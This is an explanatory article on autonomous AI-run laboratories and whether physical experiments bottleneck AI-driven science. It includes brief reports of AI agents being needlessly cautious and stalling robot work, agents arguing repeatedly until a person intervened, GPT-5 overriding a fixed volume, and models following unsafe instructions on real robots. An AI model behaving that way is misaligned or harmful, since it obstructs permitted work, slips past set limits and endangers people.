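When the researchers tested the same samples by hand, they got the same positives and negatives.

The translation worked only because the programming agent had first written a description of what each machine could do, using the machine's manual. Without these descriptions, the agent produced vague commands such as "incubate", which no machine could carry out. Jiang (2026) similarly argues that quantities and device limits must stay consistent from the written protocol through to the physical experiment, so a plausible protocol isn't enough.

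AutoDNA's agents also improved a method for building DNA one letter at a time. They found two possible washing liquids in the literature, tried both and kept the better one. Over the next rounds they added a surfactant (a soap-like substance) and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. The yield of each step rose from 93% to 98%. When they tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell slightly and they stopped.

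A small gain per letter matters because the losses multiply. At 93% per step, about 56% of strands would reach eight letters. At 97.7%, the average the researchers measured for the final procedure, about 83% would. The agents' result was comparable to what scientists had already achieved by hand and did not improve on it, but the agents reached it without being given a list of variables to adjust.

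*Nature* published a newer version of the work in November 2026. In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA translated a short quotation into DNA letters, made and stored the DNA, then read the quotation back without error. This took 11,382 machine operations, according to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. If each operation had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ruinous fault, most attempts would fail unless the system could recover.

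Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that people at the AutoDNA lab only restocked supplies and serviced the equipment. In one test, AutoDNA identified a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected. This is evidence that AutoDNA can get a known answer right, but not that it can discover a new one.

### Thirty thousand mixtures for one protein

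OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave a language model far more experiments to learn from. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make a green fluorescent protein with cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins from DNA using the contents of broken-open bacteria. The researchers set the goal of minimizing the cost per gram.

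GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 mixtures, with four copies of every mixture. Software rejected any design that used unavailable ingredients or impossible volumes. Ginkgo's machines then mixed the liquids, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 received the results as a data file, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next plates.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
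|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results or example mixtures |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began to supply extra ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed |
| 3 | 48 | GPT-5 had internet access, analysis software, more measurements and a paper on the best existing recipe; staff supplied better DNA and bacterial extract |
| 4 | 62 | Much the same set-up as round 3 |
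| 5 | 128 | Staff ranked designs by how well GPT-5's reasoning met experts' criteria |

In six months, these rounds tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that a Stanford laboratory had reported for its recipe. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5's suggestions were often sensible. It identified one group of ingredients as expensive and proposed simpler chemicals that the mixture could convert into them. Some of these, including ribose, were important in the Stanford recipe, which GPT-5 hadn't yet received. It proposed more than 20 ingredients, and several ended up in the best mixtures.

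But the 40% saving overstates what GPT-5 achieved by itself. Bacterial extract and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe. Ginkgo's procedure added a fixed amount of each to every well, less than Stanford used, so GPT-5 didn't choose these amounts. The published figures imply that the best mixture cost about $390 less per litre than Stanford's, and roughly $330 of this came from using less extract and DNA.

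GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that produced more protein from less extract and DNA. But staff had improved the extract and DNA after round 2, so it isn't clear how much of the extra protein came from GPT-5's choices. Performance jumped in round 3, when GPT-5 also received new tools and the Stanford paper. A comparison with Bayesian optimisation or random choices using the same materials would have helped separate these causes, but the results don't include one.

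The cost figure also comes from retests that people ran by hand on the best mixtures in 2-millilitre tubes, whereas GPT-5 learned mostly from tests in the small wells of automated plates. More oxygen probably reaches the liquid in the tubes. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in the wells. A mixture that costs $8 more per gram produced almost as much in tubes and more than twice as much in the wells, so it may be the better choice for automated work.

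Michael Jewett, whose laboratory developed the Stanford recipe, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". He is a well-informed outsider, but his opinion isn't a replication. The paper hadn't been peer reviewed by June 2026, according to WKNO FM's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

### A yeast laboratory that learns from failed predictions

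Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that studies how yeast copes with harmful chemicals (The Brighter Side of News, *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*). They gave its language model a smaller part in forming hypotheses because such models can make unsupported claims. Ross King, who earlier led the work on the robot scientist Adam, is the senior author of the paper on the system.

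The system started from about 60,000 recorded relationships between yeast's genes, chemistry and behaviour. A program that searches for logical rules found 735 sets of rules in these records. The researchers combined these rules with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells to get 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. They used the language model only after this, to help design experiments and write instructions for the machines.

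The researchers tested hypotheses about five amino acids, so most of the 1,933 hypotheses are still untested. The table gives the main reported results, including a follow-up on aminoadipate, a chemical that cells use when they process the amino acid lysine.

| Added to the yeast | Harmful chemical | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | The yeast grew even less than the separate effects of the two would predict |
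| Glutamate | Spermine | The yeast became more sensitive, but glutamate didn't build up in the cells as predicted |
| Arginine | Lithium | The predicted protection didn't appear |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | The results didn't support the predicted explanation |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Growth improved by about 7% for each extra millimole per litre |

The last result came from the failed prediction about glutamate. A statistical model searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for something that might explain resistance better, and it ranked aminoadipate highly. The system then tested this hypothesis. The researchers call the result the first evidence that aminoadipate protects against formic acid, though only partially. The example shows how a failed prediction can lead to a better one if the laboratory measures more than success or failure.

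### Teaching robots a new procedure

An agent can propose only experiments that the laboratory can carry out. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures that its machines followed, while GPT-5 only filled in the mixtures. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, used GPT-6 Astra to develop some of the missing procedures as well. The agents work in four stages:

1. **Model the laboratory.** From photographs, model numbers and manuals, an agent builds a 3D simulation of the equipment. It uses cameras on the robot to correct the positions.
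2. **Practise in simulation.** The agent tries ways to grip objects and looks for routes that avoid collisions.
3. **Refine on the real robot.** Small errors in the simulation matter most when the robot has to fit objects together. If a plate touches its holder too early, for example, force sensors detect the contact. The robot moves the plate slightly sideways until the force drops, then continues to lower it.
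4. **Save the skill.** The agent writes the successful procedure as a program, including checks and ways to recover. The program normally runs without the language model, which is too slow to reason about every movement during a chemical experiment.

One of the hardest tasks was loading a plate into an instrument with a spring-loaded drawer. The plate had less than half a millimetre of space on each side. At first the agent pulled the drawer with magnets that the researchers had fitted, but the magnets separated before the drawer was fully open. The force readings showed the sudden loss of resistance. The agent then found that it could hook one of the gripper's fingers behind the front panel and pull.

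Bai and colleagues also tested the whole process on quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. A person prepared the starting solutions, pipetted them into a plate and told the system what was available. The agents designed an experiment with 48 combinations of acidity and ingredients, each in two wells. After the researchers approved the plan, a pipetting robot carried out 236 commands. A robot arm then moved the plate to a sealing machine, and from there to a machine that heated it to 60 °C for eight hours and measured its light.

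The brightest wells had the highest pH tested, 10, so an even higher pH might have worked better. A closed-loop laboratory could have tested this next, but the experiment ended after one plate. The experiment therefore shows that agents can set up and run a new procedure, but it doesn't show that they can use the result to make brighter quantum dots.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, is trying to make laboratory machines easier for any agent to operate. Its Model Hardware Standard gives different machines the same basic commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set a new one. Each machine also has a file listing what the machine can measure, what the agent can change and what safety limits apply. Anthropic claims the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

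The early results come from Anthropic and its partners, not from independent tests. In one, an agent working with the company QuEra wrote a program that, without human help, returned a quantum computer's laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time. Safety limits are important because GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions on real robots in tests cited by Bai and colleagues, who argue that a laboratory shouldn't rely on the model to refuse.

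### What people did, and what went wrong

| System | Who set the goal | What people handled | Who or what judged the result | Outside replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Ginkgo | Researchers | Prepared and loaded materials, retested the best mixtures | Light measurements, GPT-5 and staff | None reported |
| Chalmers yeast system | Researchers chose the subject and limits | Moved plates between machines, restocked supplies | Growth and chemical measurements, analysis software and researchers | None reported |
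| AutoDNA | The user who typed the request | Restocked supplies, maintained machines | Agents, with researchers comparing some results with manual tests | None reported, though the code and data are public |
| Self-Building Labs | Researchers | Prepared solutions, fitted parts, approved plans | Light measurements and researchers | None reported |

People also do a lot of work that such a table doesn't show. In the first round at Ginkgo, copies of the same mixture often gave very different results. GPT-5 noted this in its notebook, which helped draw attention to the problem, but it couldn't inspect or replace the liquids. Staff tested them by hand, diluted some and changed others that were forming solids. Afterwards, the typical variation within a plate was 17%, compared with the more than 40% that GPT-5 had reported.

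Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume and put too much liquid in the wells. In the other, a mistake in converting units left only two sugars in each well, so the mixtures made no protein. The error rate of 0.4% is low, but it includes only the errors that people noticed. They might miss an amount that was wrong but possible, because the result could look like an unsuccessful mixture.

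The A-Lab's disputed materials show how software can misread a result, but the lab also has more ordinary problems. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), a *Scientific American* article that describes a night at the lab, reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop the work. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras from bed and try to fix the fault remotely. Early on, the researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

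People can at least notice a fault when it stops the machines, but *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) also warns of silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples. Bai and colleagues encountered devices that failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether a step had worked. More sensors would help with some of these faults, but the agent would still have to interpret the readings correctly. At the drug company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, and staff had to help Claude recognise that the problem was physical rather than a software bug.

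Agents can also cause delays. In Bai and colleagues' laboratory, they sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, or were so cautious about moving the robot that they held up the work. Some disagreed and kept repeating their arguments until a person settled the dispute.

### Whether the agents learn from their experiments

In the Ginkgo loop, GPT-5 learned in context, using files of earlier results to design new plates. Smith and colleagues point out that their nearly 150,000 measurements would be enough for reinforcement learning, but their six rounds didn't depend on changing GPT-5's weights. Wu and colleagues describe AI models and machines that "co-evolve", but in their process AutoDNA's agents pass results to each other in ordinary language.

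The Chalmers system stores its hypotheses, procedures and results, including failures, in a database. When it proposed that proline might protect yeast from formic acid, the database already held relevant measurements from another experiment, in which the researchers had used proline as a control. These measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave a new experiment low priority.

In Self-Building Labs, the agents also accumulate a library of skills. For example, they combined the saved procedure for opening the instrument's drawer with others for carrying plates. On a separate machine that pumps chemicals through tubes, an agent used sensor readings from five samples to calculate the volume between sensors. At a steady rate, the travel time is then

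time = volume ÷ pumping rate.

One section of tube holds 3.92 millilitres, so at 0.78 millilitres a minute, fluid takes about 302 seconds to pass through it. The agent used the same measurements to predict runs with different pumping patterns, including pauses. Its predictions were within 1.4 seconds in 12 tests that it hadn't used to fit the model, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes. This small world model helped with new tasks on the same machine, but different tubes would need new measurements.

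An agent's findings can also help with the next problem, even if the agent doesn't get better at searching. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins. Six were plentiful enough to detect with a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The mixture therefore worked for some proteins, but others would probably need another search.

The result would be more impressive if that second search took fewer experiments because of what the agent learned in the first. None of these projects has shown this across a series of different problems. Bai and colleagues say their next step is to measure whether repeated use improves performance and reduces the engineering and human help that new tasks require. The test would need to compare agents with and without their saved skills, using the same language model, because a newer model might do better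 without having learned anything from the laboratory.

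## Whether physical experiments limit AI in science

Most of the plates of protein mixtures that GPT-5 designed had to be kept warm for 20 hours, no matter how quickly it designed them. Delays like this suggest that AI can speed up science only a little until experiments get faster too. How much experiments limit AI depends on how much of a project's time goes into them and how much of that time is unavoidable.

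### How much faster a project can get

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks. Experiments take 60 of them, and reading, planning, analysis and writing take the other 40. If AI makes the experiments *a* times faster and everything else *b* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.6/a + 0.4/b)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who reasoned this way in 1967 about computers with several processors.

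| What gets faster | Experiments | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 |
| Everything else, 20 times | 60 weeks | 2 weeks | 62 weeks | 1.6 |
| Everything else becomes instant | 60 weeks | 0 weeks | 60 weeks | 1.7 |
| Experiments, 5 times | 12 weeks | 40 weeks | 52 weeks | 1.9 |
| Everything else 20 times, experiments 5 times | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 14 weeks | 7.1 |
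| The same, but 20 weeks of the experiments are fixed waiting | 28 weeks | 2 weeks | 30 weeks | 3.3 |

In this example, making experiments five times faster helps more than making all the other work instant. But the formula treats the number of experiments as fixed. If a laboratory chooses experiments well enough to need only a third as many in sequence, it saves as much time as it would by running each one three times as fast. Laboratories with enough equipment can also run experiments that don't depend on each other at the same time.

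Some of what looks like experiment time is also time spent waiting for people. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a contract laboratory that checked the identity and purity of a chemical. One measurement typically takes two or three minutes on the instrument, and the other takes about ten. Claude Opus 5 processed the raw files from both at the same time, taking 23 and 19 minutes, and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report came four days after the first measurement.

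According to the laboratory's records, hands-on processing took only about two minutes per spectrum, so Claude wasn't faster than a chemist at every step. Most of the four days was probably spent waiting, including three days before the laboratory ran a follow-up check. This is one sample in a company's own test, but it shows how AI could shorten the experimental part of a project without making any instrument faster.

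### Delays that machines can't shorten

Human cells that divide once a day take ten days to grow from a thousand to about a million, because ten doublings multiply them by 1,024. A robot can feed the cells at night but can't make them divide sooner. Researchers can sometimes use a faster-growing organism instead. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, which would reduce the time for ten doublings to 3 hours and 20 minutes. However, a result in bacteria may not hold in human cells.

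Engineers often test whether a plastic will last ten years by heating it so that it ages faster. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with each extra 10 °C. At 40 °C above normal, they would run about 16 times as fast, so ten years of ageing would take about seven and a half months. This works only if heat causes the same damage as time does. If the plastic melts or reacts in ways it wouldn't at room temperature, the engineers have to wait for it to age normally.

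Medical trials can save some time by enrolling more patients. A trial that has to observe about 100 heart attacks among people with a 1% annual risk could follow 1,000 people for ten years or 10,000 people for one. But a one-year trial can't reveal a side effect that appears in the fifth year, however many people take part.

Other delays in medicine come from rules and organisation rather than biology. Anthropic says many aspects of speeding up drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability. A better model wouldn't remove these delays by itself, but governments and companies could reduce them.

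### Mathematics, machine learning and biology

AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Anthropic reports that AI agents are also solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems each month.

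Checking can still be slow. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians hadn't verified the collection when it came out. If each manuscript took a week to check, one specialist would need about 14 years to check them all.

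Machine-learning researchers run their experiments on computers, so an AI agent can start one, measure the result and try again without needing hands. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, although its own models made that assessment. These experiments still take chips and time. If a large model takes three months to train, a researcher has to wait three months to test an improvement at full size, however quickly she thought of it. She can often learn enough from a much smaller model, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they fitted their formula to hundreds of training runs. Biologists usually have no similar small-scale substitute for testing a drug in patients.

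In biology and materials science, ideas can accumulate faster than laboratories can test them. *The Lab That Learns*, an August 2026 article in *Science* by Abolhasani of the PoLARIS group, discusses this gap. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he proposes linking instruments, robots, software and data so that laboratories can use each other's results and repeat fewer experiments. Scientists would still set the goals and interpret the evidence.

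A laboratory running nonstop at PoLARIS's pace would complete 240 experiments a day. If software proposed 1,000 recipes a day, the queue would grow by 760 a day, and a faster model would only make it grow faster. Linked laboratories could share the work and avoid testing the same recipe twice, but each experiment would take as long as before. To rely on each other's results, the laboratories would have to record how they made and measured every sample.

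A better model can still help by identifying the most promising candidates to test first. Anthropic asked Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that bind to a target protein. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs for 15 targets. Of these, 354 bound their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was 23 to 35%, depending on the model and set-up, while Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%. At 35%, a laboratory must test about three designs to find one that works, compared with seven to ten at the usual rate. The comparison is approximate because the usual rate comes from a public database that covers other targets.

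Claude worked for 24 or 48 hours on designs that would take a specialist weeks or months, but the laboratory tests still took weeks. If design used to take eight weeks and testing four, cutting design to two days would make the project 2.8 times as fast. The tests were also necessary, because success rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%, and none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to bind to it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on a difficult target where the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

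### When old experiments can replace new ones

Claude produced these designs with specialist programs that predict how proteins fold and fit together, the best known of which is DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's second version learned from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had determined and from large collections of amino-acid sequences whose shapes nobody knew. In a 2020 contest, it predicted shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. Biologists can now often start from a prediction instead of spending a year on a measurement.

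Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to a narrow, specialised source of data that scientists had collected over decades. That source is the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971. Every entry pairs a sequence of amino acids with the positions of atoms. Scientific journals came to require researchers to deposit their structures there, so the collection didn't depend on a few laboratories choosing to share. A protein-structure prediction contest also gave developers a trustworthy score, since they couldn't have seen the answers.

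The sequences without known shapes helped because they were, in effect, the results of natural experiments. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other. Comparing the same protein across thousands of species therefore gave AlphaFold evidence of which parts lie close together.

The Protein Data Bank's American branch has estimated that determining a typical structure again would cost about $100,000. At that price, replacing the 170,000 structures AlphaFold learned from would cost $17 billion. AlphaFold therefore shows that a model can reuse experiments on a huge scale, but not that it could have learned protein folding without them. Few other fields have such records. Chemists, for example, rarely publish the recipes that failed and often describe the successful ones loosely. Doctors also can't predict from a protein's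 shape alone what will happen to a patient who takes a drug that binds to it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

DNA databases are another large store of past measurements, most of which biologists have never studied closely. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found the system in these databases with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

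The researchers asked AI agents to find unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed them down to 20 promising systems, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). In one of them, an agent found a long series of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the new family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

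Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described an enzyme of this kind in a virus that infects bacteria, along with the stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene.

Anthropic's first check needed no new experiment because other researchers had published data in 2022 on the RNA that one of these viruses produced during an infection. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team found many small RNA molecules from the repeats in these data. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNA molecules again. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses this RNA, or what the system does for the virus.

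Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across them in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes. His group hadn't published its findings, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a paper about them. He said the group had identified the repeats more than a year earlier, partly from the same 2022 data. Seth Shipman, another biologist, confirmed that he and others had known about the systems for years.

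Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on what he had shared. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team can't read them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the whole system. Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that anyone had taken his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six people who wrote up the result are senior molecular biologists.

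Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agent's transcript shows it reading the DNA directly and noticing the repeats. They also found signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that Claude could spot such a pattern, but something in its training or instructions could still have made it look in the right place. A better test would be to ask the agents to find systems that biologists had discovered but never discussed with an AI.

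Finding the enzymes seems to have been the quick part. Mestre came across them in 2022 and was still studying them four years later. Anthropic's agents found them in less than a day but did not determine their function. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### Skill at the bench

Even with a good plan, someone has to carry out the experiment. Anthropic says its scientists do all the laboratory work in this programme, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that biology will need robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct, and that robotics isn't close to producing them. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people have it but struggle to put it into words, so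 a model trained on written protocols may lack it.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether language models could help novices with laboratory work. Of the people with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. This result is consistent with practical skill mattering more than written advice, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The models also dated from mid-2025. Because the trial tested advice to beginners, it provides little evidence about how much the same models would help a trained scientist or how well an agent could control a robot.

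### Whether AI needs practice in the world

A model may also need practice to become good at planning research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI system can't become good at most things without practising them, and that AI companies lack the data for this practice. The internet contains a lot of writing about negotiating or running a company, but few records of every step people took and what resulted. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He thinks programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

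Greater sample efficiency wouldn't solve this problem, he says, because even a learner that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. He doubts that simulation would solve it either. The value of a product depends on what millions of customers will choose, and nobody knows that until the product is on sale.

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a company cut its AI off from the world and let it improve itself against tests, the AI's scores could rise without the AI becoming more useful. For example, Reed says software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test.

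Reed's argument about customers applies less well to natural science. Whether a protein binds doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a simulation can sometimes predict it. Claude's minibinders are also evidence that a model can do well at a practical task by combining its general knowledge with specialist tools. But those tools had learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so people had already done the practical work. Reed's argument is strongest for questions where no such measurements exist, such as what ARTs do.

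An AI company could also get the practice it needs without selling its models throughout the economy. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that AI companies could recreate parts of the economy themselves, though it would take time and a lot of money. Anthropic's new laboratory is a small step in that direction. It could give models reliable feedback on molecular biology, but it wouldn't teach them to run a clinical trial.

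### The case for rapid progress anyway

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. The essay lists slow experiments and missing data among the limits on AI, but argues that progress could still be about ten times as fast. Reed cites the forecast as a sign that Amodei thinks other abilities follow almost trivially from automated AI research, but the essay is more cautious than that.

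By Amdahl's law, a project can become ten times as fast only if at least 90% of its original time can be shortened. A field can also progress faster by choosing better projects, so Amodei's argument doesn't require every project to speed up this much. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, often new tools for measuring or changing living things, and that more talented researchers could have made many of them years earlier.

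CRISPR is one of his examples. Researchers first reported the repeats in 1987, but nobody turned them into a general tool for editing genes until 2012. Slow cell growth can't account for most of those 25 years. For much of that time, few people were working on the repeats, and there were too few DNA sequences to compare. In 2005, researchers found an important clue to the system's purpose by matching the DNA between the repeats to known viruses. An AI system could have made that comparison quickly, but only after someone had sequenced the viruses.

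Amodei also argues that trials are often slow because many drugs barely work. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug. A trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a drug that raises recovery to 55%. It would need fewer than 40 in each group if the drug raised recovery to 80%. More effective drugs could make trials much smaller and quicker to fill, although researchers would still need large groups to find rare side effects.

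This makes his forecast more plausible for discoveries than for treatments. Suppose AI finds ten times as many good drug candidates each year from 2027, but each still takes ten years to develop. Patients would get no extra drugs until 2037, and then ten times as many a year. To get them sooner, companies would have to shorten development, but regulators may be reluctant to accept a few months of follow-up for a drug that people take for life.
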